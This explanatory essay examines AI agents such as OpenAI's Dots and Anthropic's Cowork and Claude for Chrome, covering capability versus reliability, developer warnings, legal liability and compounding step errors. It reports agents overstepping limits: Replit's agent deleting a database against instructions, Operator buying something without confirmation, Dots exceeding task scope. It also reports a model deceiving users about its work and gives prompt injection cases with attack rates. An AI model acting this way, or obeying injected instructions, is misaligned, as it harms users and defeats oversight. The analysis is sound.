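# Developer Warnings About AI Agents and the Gap Between Capability and Reliability

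## Agent products, capability and reliability

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI released Dots, AI agents that schedule meetings, write documents, debug software and do other work for users. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* described them as "remarkably capable", and the technology columnist Casey Newton agreed in *OpenAI connects the Dots* (2026) after using one for a couple of hours. OpenAI also cautioned that Dots can still make mistakes and that users should review consequential work, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026).

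Companies that sell AI agents often promote what their products can do while also warning users about them. These messages are compatible because the promotion concerns capability, meaning what an agent can achieve at least some of the time, while the warning concerns reliability, meaning how consistently the agent performs and how serious its failures are. A product can be strong in one and weak in the other, so users need to know about both when deciding what work to hand over.

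### What an agent is

An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or code. Definitions vary, however. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey from Duke University, compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses delegation (systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user), with Anthropic's, which stresses control (systems in which a language model directs its own process and its own use of tools). The programmer Simon Willison has a shorter definition that fits both and better describes how an agent works: a language model calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

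A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold, the software around the model, turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop for acting. The scaffold sends the model the goal and a description of the available tools. The model writes a request, such as to open a file. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This loop repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the scaffold stops it. Observing, acting and checking all happen inside this loop. The model uses the result of each request as an observation when writing the next, and it checks its work by making another request, such as reopening a saved file to see whether the change was saved.

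Newton gave a Dot an insurance broker's form about a new office building, with questions about the number of floors and the sprinklers. The Dot found the lease, checked city websites, read budget documents and asked Newton follow-up questions. It could then answer all but two of the broker's questions. A run is one complete attempt like this by one agent at one task.

An agent product is the agent as a company sells it, with its model, software, permissions and safeguards. OpenAI's Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company had released earlier in the month it unveiled them, as CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI gave each Dot a cloud computer and browser, plugins for up to 4,000 applications, and rules that let users allow, block or require approval for particular actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*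 (2026) also describes a separate check before a Dot acts. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that a new Dot starts with access to little beyond its own virtual computer and asks for more as its tasks require. These features affect what goes wrong and how often, so a test of GPT-6 Astra in a different scaffold is not a test of Dots.

Mistakes are also more serious when agents make them. Ortutay (2026) explained in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, on the launch of a rival to Dots, that a chatbot can help a person draft an email, whereas an agent can in theory read a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it. A person reading a chatbot's answer has a chance to notice an error before acting on it, but an agent's wrong action has already changed something by the time anyone looks.

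*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects three incidents that show the difference between AI systems giving advice and taking action. A New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice, which could do harm only if a business owner followed it. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's earlier agent Operator made an unauthorized purchase that bypassed the user's confirmation. In those two cases, the mistake took effect without anyone having to act on it. Some such effects can be reversed with a backup or a refund, but others can't, such as those of an email that someone has already read.

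### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can achieve at least some of the time under given conditions, so one success is enough to show it. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails.

Rabanser and colleagues took these four parts from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. An agent is consistent if repeated attempts at the same task turn out the same way. It is robust if it still works despite small changes, such as a web service timing out or a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". It is predictable if it can recognize when it is likely to fail. It is safe, in the narrow sense used here, if the damage stays small when something goes wrong. *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same research by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan,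 compares these qualities to what people mean by a reliable coworker, someone who gets the same thing right today and tomorrow, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that other people can fix.

An agent can be capable without being reliable, and vice versa. A pocket calculator can do very little but is extremely reliable within its range. Rabanser and colleagues studied 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

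Capability is also much easier to see than reliability. Newton's column describes about seven jobs that a Dot handled well in an afternoon, from turning down a radio appearance to drafting a meeting agenda. This is good evidence that a Dot can do such work but weak evidence about how often it fails, since an agent that botches one job in ten would still complete seven in a row without a mistake almost half the time.

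### Two agents that average 90%

Suppose two agents each average 90% on the same 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 90 tasks and fails the other ten. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of solving each task, and every attempt is independent. If a test runs each task once, the steady agent scores 90 and the erratic agent scores close to 90, so the scores don't reveal which agent is which. A second run would distinguish them, because the steady agent would fail the same ten tasks again, while the erratic agent's two sets of failures would have only one task in common on average.

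The steady agent is more useful to someone who can learn which tasks it fails. A bookkeeper might put the same 100 kinds of invoice through the agent every month. After checking the first month's work closely, the bookkeeper knows which ten kinds to do by hand and can leave the other 90 to the agent. The erratic agent also gets about ten invoices wrong each month, but they are mostly different ones each time, so the bookkeeper has to check all 100 to find them.

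The erratic agent is better for someone who can check each result and try again, such as a programmer with a good set of automated tests, because rerunning the steady agent will never solve the ten tasks it fails. The erratic agent fails about ten of the 100 tasks on the first attempt and about one of those ten on the second. After a third attempt, the chance that any given task remains unsolved is one in a thousand. This takes about 111 runs in total, compared with 100 for a single attempt at every task.

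Retrying works only if the result is easy to check, the check is trustworthy, and a failed attempt has no lasting effects. A programmer can throw away bad code, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier has already sent the money. Learning the pattern of failures works only if the tasks recur, or if the ten failures share a feature that a person can recognize. A user who brings one new task and cannot check the result faces the same one-in-ten chance of failure with either agent.

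By the definitions above, the erratic agent is the more capable of the two, since it can solve all 100 tasks some of the time and the steady agent can only ever solve 90. The steady agent is more consistent, even though their averages are identical. Real agents fall somewhere between the two, but they are still quite erratic. Rabanser and colleagues report that agents that can solve a task often fail it on repeated attempts under identical conditions.

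Researchers use several measures to distinguish capability from reliability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, so it tracks capability and favors erratic agents. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, which favors consistent agents and makes it a measure of reliability. For long tasks, researchers also use the per-step error rate, which is the chance that a single step goes wrong, and the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A 50% time horizon mainly measures capability, because the agent fails as often as it succeeds on tasks of that length.

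### Accuracy, attacks and intentions

Rabanser and colleagues say, roughly, that reliability concerns the nature of an agent's failures, while accuracy concerns their rate. People often mistake average accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right, for reliability. But an average counts a misformatted date and a deleted folder as one failure each, and it does not show whether the failures were foreseeable.

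They consider the objection that if accuracy gets high enough, it may not matter what the rare failures look like. They reply that unsupervised, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before that became true, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there. The range is their judgment and they do not derive it, but it looks sensible when converted into failure rates. An agent that does 200 jobs a day fails twice a day at 99% accuracy, about once every five days at 99.9%, and about once every 500 days at 99.999%. One failure every five days might be fine for customer emails, but probably not for wire transfers.

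An agent's failure rate on ordinary inputs does not measure its resistance to attackers, who look for inputs that make it fail every time. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a page, file or message to make an agent act against its user's wishes. An agent could handle 999 out of 1,000 ordinary web pages correctly and still follow every planted instruction it met. Rabanser and colleagues therefore confine their measurements to natural variation and incidental faults, although they mention prompt injection among the weaknesses found by research on robustness.

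OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, separates misaligned goals from execution errors. An assistant that deletes every file when asked to clean up the desktop has the wrong goal, while one that understands a medical question but gives an incorrect dosage has made an execution error. OpenAI also counts obeying malicious instructions hidden in a website as a misaligned goal, so its categories don't quite match those of the reliability researchers. Although a user who has lost files may not care which kind of failure occurred, the remedies differ, because a clarifying question would have prevented the deletion but not the dosage error.

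An agent can also misbehave consistently, in which case making it more consistent would not help. The day before OpenAI released Dots, it announced that it had scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Newton reported that the company did so partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

### Assistance and unattended automation

How much failure a user can tolerate depends heavily on whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where someone does this review, from automation, where no one does. They say that augmentation tools get a reliability "discount" because of the reviewer.

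How much human review reduces the harm from an agent's mistakes depends on the reviewer. Suppose an agent writes 100 emails to customers and ten contain a serious mistake. If the emails go out unreviewed, ten customers get a bad one. If an employee reads every draft and catches nine of the ten mistakes, only one customer does. But reviewing takes the employee's time, and there is little point in using the agent if reading a draft properly takes as long as writing one. For some kinds of assistance, inconsistency is even welcome. People don't want a creative writing tool to produce the same story every time.

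The same product can fall on either side of this line. The American Bazaar recounts an example from OpenAI in which an early tester's Dot noticed that the tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved. If the tester had let the Dot send invoices without asking, its error rate would have been the same, but the tolerable error rate would have been far lower. Whether a model is reliable enough therefore depends on the action, the permissions and the harm a mistake would do. The approval step also has to work. Operator's unauthorized purchase got past the point at which the user should have been able to stop it.

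OpenAI's caution about consequential work means, in effect, that users should have the agent assist with that work rather than hand it over. This is slightly at odds with the product's main attraction, which is that it keeps working between conversations, when the user is doing something else.

### Developer disclosure and agent self-report

Users learn about an agent's failings from their own experience, from outside tests, and partly from developer disclosure, which is what the company says about the product. Disclosure includes launch posts, on-screen warnings and the "research preview" label, which marks an early release that may change, work unevenly or be withdrawn. The most detailed form is usually the system card, a report the developer publishes on a model's or product's tests, risks and safeguards.

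An agent's self-report is what it states about its own work in a particular run, such as that it sent the email, that the tests passed, or that it is 80% confident in a figure. A Dot went quiet for about ten seconds on stage at its launch event, then reported that it was still checking. The audience had no way of knowing whether this self-report was accurate.

A developer writes its disclosure before the run and for every user at once, so it can offer at most failure rates and known weak spots. That would be enough for the steady agent, because the developer could publish the list of ten tasks. No advance statement could identify which of the erratic agent's runs would fail, so the user would have to check each result or rely on the agent's own report. The fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was so serious because an agent that misreports what it did leaves the user without a warning in the runs that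 need one.

An agent's stated confidence can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates the tasks that succeed from those that fail. The erratic agent could state 90% confidence on every task and be perfectly calibrated, but its user still wouldn't know which results to check.

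## What developers warn of when they release an agent, and why

OpenAI's advice to review a Dot's consequential work followed a pattern Anthropic set two years earlier. In October 2024, Anthropic announced its first agent for operating a computer and said in the announcement that it was error-prone. Since then, both companies have attached a label, caution or restriction to each of their main agents.

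| Release | Product | What it does | Label or limit at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Lets the model Claude see a screen, click and type | Public beta for developers |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Uses websites through its own browser | Research preview for a limited group |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Combines a browser, a terminal and connected apps | Confirmation before high-impact actions |
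| August 2025 | Anthropic's Claude for Chrome | Acts inside the user's browser | Research preview for 1,000 subscribers |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Cowork | Works on files and documents | Research preview for subscribers to Max, a costly plan |
| March 2026 | Computer use in Cowork | Operates the user's own desktop | Research preview for Max and the cheaper Pro plan |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's Dots | Work continuously from their own cloud computers | Approval rules and a separate check before actions |
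| October 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Duet | Watches connected apps and takes on tasks | Research preview with a waitlist |

### Labels and public cautions

A release-stage label such as "beta" or "research preview" is the shortest kind of warning, and a developer can use it without saying what could go wrong.

Developers' public warnings about agents usually include specifics. In its 2024 announcement of computer use, Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone", said the agent had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming, and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. It also reported a score of 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks on which people score around 70% to 75%. That score supports the warning, since an agent that fails about six in seven tasks needs supervision.

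By 2026 developers' warnings no longer matched benchmark scores so closely. In February Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 73% on a revised version of OSWorld, roughly level with people. A month later Anthropic let Claude operate subscribers' own Macs, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude can now control your Mac* called the most ambitious consumer agent to date. Anthropic still warned that "computer use is still early", in a passage that Claw Times quoted. Engadget's *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer* reported that Anthropic also recommended keeping the feature away from sensitive information, even though Claude should ask permission before acting.

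Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave perhaps the bluntest warning of the period when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. He wrote on X that he would describe it to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental" and would not yet trust it with "high-stakes uses" or a lot of personal information. OpenAI acknowledged "more risks than with previous models", according to *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*, a news story archived on News Sniffer. Altman sounded quite different when he introduced Dots fourteen months later. He compared them to "an AI helper that always has your back", CBS News reported.

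Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Duet can make mistakes when deciding what needs the user's attention and what can wait, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet To Challenge OpenAI And Meta* (2026). The company promoted this same ability in *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), where it wrote, "What makes Claude Duet so helpful is its judgment." Such mistakes are hard to catch. If Duet wrongly decides that an email can wait, the user may not learn of it until it is too late to answer.

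### Documented limits and built-in restrictions

Help pages tend to be more practical than launch posts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, listed safeguards including confirmations, monitoring for prompt injection, and a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. OpenAI acknowledged that these measures "don't eliminate all risks" and told users to connect only the apps a task needs, stop the agent if something seems suspicious, and avoid vague prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything."

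In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots as agents "built to handle everything". The slogan does not necessarily conflict with the earlier advice, because the model and its safeguards had both changed. But a customer who had followed that advice would want to know what OpenAI had measured since then that made open-ended delegation acceptable.

Some documented limits concern the safeguards themselves. Elon Musk's company xAI tells users in *Use Grok Bot* that its agent will ask for approval before certain actions, such as deleting data or accepting legal terms. It adds that an approval "does not reverse work already completed", which is easy to overlook. Rejecting the fifth step of a task stops that step but does not undo the first four.

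In *Databot is not a flotation device*, Posit, which makes data analysis software, warned that its agent will make coding mistakes, which people without coding skills may not notice. It also warned that users can unintentionally steer the agent toward an analysis that supports what they already believe. By warning about coding mistakes, Posit was in effect telling potential customers who can't code that the product is a bad fit for them.

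Unlike all of these, restrictions work even if the user reads nothing. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI prohibited Operator from banking and from applying for jobs. OpenAI also required the agent to ask before significant actions such as submitting an order or sending an email, which Futurism saw as undercutting the idea of an agent that acts on a person's behalf. Claude for Chrome launched with blocks on financial, adult and pirated-content sites, and it asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data.

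Anthropic promises that Duet "checks with you before it acts on your behalf". It also uses a classifier, an automated system, to screen and approve Duet's proposed actions. To judge how much supervision Duet gets, a user would need to know which actions go to a person and which go only to the classifier.

### Warnings to investors

US securities rules also require companies that sell shares to the public to describe, under the heading "risk factors", what makes an investment in them speculative or risky. Apple warned in its November 2024 annual report that new technologies such as AI features could expose users to harmful or inaccurate content. Microsoft has told investors for years that AI algorithms and training methods may be flawed. Anthropic had to meet the same disclosure requirement when it filed to go public in October 2026.

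A risk factor describes how an agent's mistakes could harm the company through lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation, which doesn't help someone deciding whether to let the agent send an invoice. Companies also have a reason to list many risks, because shareholders may sue over a risk that was left out, but nobody sues over a listed risk that never materialized. Listing a risk is therefore weak evidence that the company considers it likely.

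### What a stage label asserts

Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* defines the company's two labels. A research preview is "earlier in development" and more likely to change significantly before general release. A beta is further along and "stable enough for regular use". With either label, Anthropic warns that performance and reliability may vary and that it may drop the feature.

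These definitions describe stages of development and give no error rate, so an agent that fails one run in a thousand would fit them as well as one that fails one run in five. "Stable enough for regular use" comes closest to a claim about reliability, but it depends on what the regular use is. The labels also don't indicate how serious a failure would be. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that within two days in November 2026, the company applied "beta" both to a feature that links Claude to users' bank accounts and to a tool for sorting corporate spending by cost code.

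When a developer stops calling an agent a research preview, customers may learn little about its reliability. Anthropic, for example, released Cowork as a research preview to Max subscribers on January 12, 2026, extended it to Pro subscribers four days later, and made it generally available on April 9, 87 days after the first release. The release note for general availability announces support for macOS and Windows and new controls that let companies decide which employees may use which features. It gives no error rate, test result or reliability threshold. Anthropic may well have had internal evidence that Cowork worked better in April than in January, but customers could not tell from the note how much it had improved or on which tasks.

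Even after a product becomes generally available, the features most likely to surprise a user may still be in preview or beta. Anthropic added computer use to Cowork as a research preview 17 days before Cowork's general release, and the note for that release doesn't mention computer use. In July, Anthropic extended Cowork to the web and phones by running sessions on its own servers, and it labeled that extension a beta.

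Claude for Chrome is the better example of what a label can mean. Anthropic opened it in August 2025 to 1,000 subscribers paying $100 to $200 a month, according to a news item that OurCrowd reposted. The company published the success rate of prompt injection attacks in its own tests, which covered 29 attack scenarios in 123 test cases. In one scenario, a malicious email contained instructions to delete the user's messages, presented as mailbox hygiene. When Claude was operating autonomously, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new safeguards and 11.2% succeeded with them. On a smaller set of attacks specific to browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields, the safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero.

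On November 24, 2025, Anthropic moved Claude for Chrome to beta and opened it to all Max subscribers. That day it reported that attacks, the main danger, succeeded about 1% of the time against its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, in a browser when the attacker could adapt and try repeatedly. Anthropic wrote that even 1% was a meaningful risk. The rate was 11.2% in August, but the two tests used different attacks, so the results are not directly comparable. Anthropic also reduced supervision of the agent by letting customers approve a plan once and have the agent carry it out without further questions.

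These rates apply only to pages and emails designed to hijack the agent, so the chance that Claude for Chrome would be hijacked during an average task was lower than one in nine.

### What OpenAI published about Dots

OpenAI added an appendix about Dots to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it launched them. The appendix contains far more information than a label could.

OpenAI ran two automated tests of prompt injection. In one, Dots received 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs. About a third of the emails, 16,600 in total, were attacks, and none succeeded. In the other, an attacking model kept rewriting a single email in response to what the Dot did. It made 2,638 attempts across 100 separate chains, and none succeeded.

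The zero result is reassuring, but the true success rate could be as high as roughly 3% per attack chain. At that rate, 100 independent chains would all fail about one time in twenty. This limit applies only to attackers like the one OpenAI used. Human testers did find weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios. It then launched Dots with "known vulnerabilities", arguing that attacks usually took considerable setup and were often hard to reproduce.

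The results on ordinary multi-task work are less dramatic but more troubling. OpenAI gave Dots an initial task, then five or ten related ones, then a final one. The limits on what a Dot could do often changed along the way without an explicit announcement, so it had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. The Dots committed no severe breaches, but they moderately exceeded the scope of a task in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and in 19.7% with ten. Examples include carrying information between unrelated tasks and editing a shared document. Results with ten intervening tasks improved when OpenAI gave the model an explicit budget for reasoning.

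OpenAI also tested how Dots respond when a task's permissions or scope change partway through. They responded appropriately in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 explicit changes of permission. They made no mistakes across 151 tasks that included misleading hints. In work scenarios that OpenAI picked because they were likely to cause trouble, the rate of severe misbehavior was 0.84%. GPT-6 Astra, the underlying model, did worse on a test of respecting warnings. In about 15% to 17% of runs, it kept pursuing an action that a warning prohibited, however much simulated time OpenAI gave it.

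These figures describe misbehavior under difficult conditions, and OpenAI cautions that some of them are not representative of normal use. The appendix shows that Dots resist malicious emails quite well, but it contains no estimate of how often they complete everyday office work correctly, such as putting the right amount on an invoice.

### Informing users

The simplest explanation for a warning is that it is true and customers need it. A responsible developer warns customers if an agent fails often enough to matter, the developer knows more about the failures than customers do, and customers who knew about the failures would use the agent differently, for example by keeping it away from their bank accounts.

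The published tests support the premises about failure and unequal knowledge. The claim that warnings enable people to act differently is less certain, because it depends on the wording. "Can make mistakes" is true of every agent and every human assistant, so a customer who reads it learns almost nothing about this agent. The results on chained tasks are more useful, because a user could infer from them that it is sensible to restate the limits of a job after giving a Dot several others. OpenAI put those results in the twelfth section of a technical document with 99 figures, while the advice most users saw was to review consequential work.

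The idea that developers warn people to inform them explains some warnings much better than others. It accounts for Posit's note about coding skills, the help page's advice on prompts, and the attack rates reported for Claude for Chrome, but it explains a bare label poorly. Whether even a good warning changes people's behavior is a separate, empirical question.

### Learning from a limited release

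Developers most often defend previews as a way to learn. In its *Operator System Card*, OpenAI conceded that its testers' findings might not fully capture the worst real-world risks, so it would release Operator to a limited group, monitor how people used it, and strengthen the safeguards "before broader release". Altman applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT agent when he advised against high-stakes uses until OpenAI had studied and improved the agent in real conditions.

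The argument assumes that laboratory tests miss some failures that occur in real use, and that a small release exposes those failures while limiting the harm. It also assumes that the developer watches closely enough to find the failures and fixes them before giving more people access.

Laboratory tests can miss rare faults that appear soon after release. If a fault affects one run in a thousand, a test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. If 1,000 subscribers then each give the agent five tasks a day, the fault will occur about five times on the first day. Real users also expose the agent to strange file names, half-broken websites and badly worded requests that a tester might never think of.

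The last premise is the easiest to challenge. Even if previews reveal faults, a developer might expand access for other reasons, such as a competitor launching something similar or having more computing capacity. Cowork went from Max to Pro subscribers in four days, which is not long to find and fix rare problems, although the extra users would have helped to find them. Unless the developer announced a condition for expansion in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether it expanded for these other reasons or because it had learned from the preview.

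The lessons are also hard to apply because the model behind an agent can change. When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, it ran on a model derived from GPT-4o. In May, the company replaced that model with a version of its reasoning model o3 but kept the same layered approach to safety (OpenAI, 2025). Four months of experience with the old model would still have helped OpenAI improve confirmations and site restrictions, but it would have been less useful for predicting the new model's mistakes. OpenAI then folded Operator into ChatGPT agent and later replaced ChatGPT agent with another product. When OpenAI retired each product, it did not announce that the product had become reliable enough to drop its warnings.

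### Legal liability

A more cynical explanation is that warnings protect the developer in court. Some of the claims people could bring over losses caused by an agent, such as negligent misrepresentation and failure to warn, depend partly on whether they relied on the product reasonably and knew about its dangers. A prominent warning makes heavy reliance look less reasonable, so it helps the developer even if no customer changes what they do.

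Moffatt v. Air Canada, a February 2024 ruling from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows one limit of this protection. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

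Air Canada argued that the correct information was available through the link. It also argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Finally, Air Canada invoked its contract with passengers but did not provide the relevant parts. The tribunal rejected all three arguments. It said Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

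The general information did not protect Air Canada because the chatbot had given a specific answer to a specific question, and Moffatt had reasonably believed it. People sometimes read too much into the case. Air Canada relied on a correct web page and its contract terms, not on a notice beside the chatbot that its answers could be wrong. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

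Such notices helped OpenAI in Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case in Georgia. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued after ChatGPT gave a journalist an invented claim that he had embezzled money. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could produce false information. The court found that, given this warning, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact. The journalist had found out fairly quickly that it was false.

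Neither dispute involved an agent that took an action, and the reasoning in Walters may not apply to one that does. The journalist in that case could check ChatGPT's statement before using it, but someone whose agent buys the wrong ticket has nothing to check until the purchase is complete. The developer would have to argue that delegating the purchase was unreasonable, which is an awkward argument for a company that sold the agent for that purpose.

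The liability explanation has other weaknesses. Much of a developer's legal protection comes from its contract terms, which few people read. In 2025 OpenAI's terms of use capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid over the previous year, whichever was greater, and that cap did not depend on Altman's post on X. Product liability law also limits how much a warning can protect a company. Under the American Law Institute's summary of that law, which many US courts follow, a company generally can't just warn about a danger it could reasonably have removed by changing the design.

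A precise warning can hurt the company that gives it. Anyone suing Anthropic over an attack on Claude for Chrome in its first months could have cited the 11.2% rate as proof that the company knew of the risk. A developer concerned only with lawsuits would probably prefer broad wording that covers every failure without admitting to any specific one. The liability argument therefore explains vague warnings much better than detailed ones.

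### Securities suits

Risk factors have a more direct legal purpose. Investors who lose money can sue a company for misleading them about something material. The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many statements about the future if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them, and courts apply a similar doctrine of their own. A company that predicts rapid growth from its agents is therefore better protected from such suits if it also explains how the agents might fail.

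This protection covers predictions but not false statements about the present, and a company can mislead investors by presenting something as a possibility after it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to pursue such a claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google had discovered a flaw that exposed users' private data, but Alphabet stated in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. An AI company that knows its agents have deleted customers' files would face a similar problem if it wrote only that agents "could" do so.

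The 1995 law's protection also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic could not use it for the filing for its own offering, although the courts' own doctrine might still help. Anthropic also had a strong incentive to disclose because investors can sue over a material omission from a company's offering documents without proving that the company intended to deceive them.

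The securities argument, though, explains little about the warnings users see. Anthropic was calling computer use error-prone two years before it filed to sell shares. A launch post can come up in a shareholder suit, but the warning about scrolling and dragging is addressed to programmers and seems of little use to investors.

### Expectations and advertising

Warnings can also be good marketing. One argument is that they limit disappointment. Customers judge a product against what they expected, and early agents fail visibly. A customer who expected an experiment will forgive more than one who expected a finished tool, so calling the agent an experiment lets the developer launch early and keep its reputation.

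The launch of Cowork offers some support. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) raised the concern that AI tools produce error-filled work that takes time to correct. Anthropic replied that Cowork had the same architecture as Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and that engineers would not trust Claude Code if its output needed constant cleanup. Anthropic also promised "much more agency than you'd see in a regular conversation", according to PPC Land's *Anthropic opens Claude Code's automation power to everyone with Cowork*. Customers heard that professionals already depended on the technology. But Anthropic also labeled Cowork a research preview, which prepared customers for faults and gave the company an excuse for them while it still got credit for whatever worked.

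But a developer can manage expectations honestly, because lowering them makes them more accurate if the product really is uneven. The objection holds only if the developer raises expectations in the headline and lowers them in the small print, so that customers buy the product based on the headline but have their complaints judged by the small print.

The other version is that warnings help sell the product, because a company that calls its product risky implies that it is powerful. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was adding safeguards as a precaution. That statement probably impressed some readers.

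This theory can explain only warnings that make an agent sound powerful. Admitting that an agent has trouble scrolling or might order the wrong food makes it look worse, and these admissions are the most relevant to reliability. OpenAI, for example, admitted that Operator struggled with managing calendars, which Futurism pointed out is a major productivity task.

### Telling the motives apart

A company can have several of these motives at once, and its lawyers, engineers and marketers may each have a different one. Still, the motives predict somewhat different behavior.

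How specific a warning is probably reveals the most about why a developer gave it. A developer that wants to inform people has a reason to give rates, conditions and examples, whereas one that wants legal cover or lower expectations can be general. The attack rates for Claude for Chrome and the appendix on Dots look like real attempts to inform, at least for readers willing to look for them, but the labels do not.

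It also matters whether the warning loses the developer sales. OpenAI made Operator less appealing by prohibiting banking, and Posit discouraged customers who can't code. A caution under a headline about handling everything loses far fewer sales. Waitlists are harder to interpret. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026) reported that Duet is open only to US subscribers who get through a waitlist. This keeps away people who would otherwise use it, but a waitlist can also create excitement or ration scarce computing power.

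Restrictions on an agent help show whether a developer's warnings are sincere or just advertising. If OpenAI had warned about Operator's mistakes only to make it sound exciting, it would have had little reason to add confirmations that slowed the product down. Sherwood News thought users would probably spend more time supervising Operator than they would need to do the task themselves. OpenAI reported that its safeguards had reduced the rate of mistakes by about 90%. Restrictions are weaker evidence of whether a developer is concerned about users or about lawsuits, because preventing a mistake prevents both the harm and the suit.

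The best test of the learning argument is what happens when a warning ends, because a developer that is learning should be able to name the evidence that changed its mind. Anthropic partly did so for Claude for Chrome, but the release note for Cowork's general availability contains no such evidence. A developer would be even more convincing if it published its threshold before the preview began. For example, it could promise to remove the label once the agent completed 99% of a fixed set of tasks without serious error in five consecutive runs. Outsiders could then see whether the developer removed the label because of the evidence or to meet a business schedule.

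### Who bears the responsibility

Critics argue that warnings shift responsibility from the company that built the agent to the person who used it. The company sells subscriptions by advertising the agent's autonomy, but if something goes wrong, it can point out that it told the user to check. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a related pattern, in which a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little power to control, which protects the system's maker.

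Developers reply that the user is the right person to decide. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* says that "consequential decisions remain with the user", and OpenAI promises to keep "important decisions in your hands". They have a point, since an agent's developer doesn't know which client is about to leave or which folder holds the only copy of a contract. People would also have reason to object if a company took such decisions away from them. The developers have also added classifiers, site blocks and monitoring, so they don't rely on users alone.

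The reply is strongest when the user makes the decision. If a Dot shows its user an invoice with the amount and the recipient, and the user approves it without looking, most people would assign the user much of the blame. The reply is much weaker when the user is never asked to decide. A Dot that carries a client's details into an unrelated task has not asked anyone first, and Duet's user can't review an email that Duet didn't mention. In those cases the user had no better chance than the company to prevent the mistake, and knew much less about how often to expect it.

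## How errors accumulate over many steps

In OpenAI's tests, Dots exceeded the scope of a task more than twice as often after ten intervening tasks as after five. Longer tasks give any agent more chances to go wrong, so an agent that almost never fails at a single step can still fail at most long tasks. Its per-step error rate and what happens after an error determine how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

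### The basic formula

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is p^n.

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time at each step completes the task about 90% of the time. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but the second makes a tenth as many errors.

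*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate the longest task an agent can complete. An agent that must succeed with probability s can complete a task of up to about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the probability of completing each step correctly and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Success rate per step | Steps it can complete half the time | Steps it can complete 90% of the time |
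|---|---|---|
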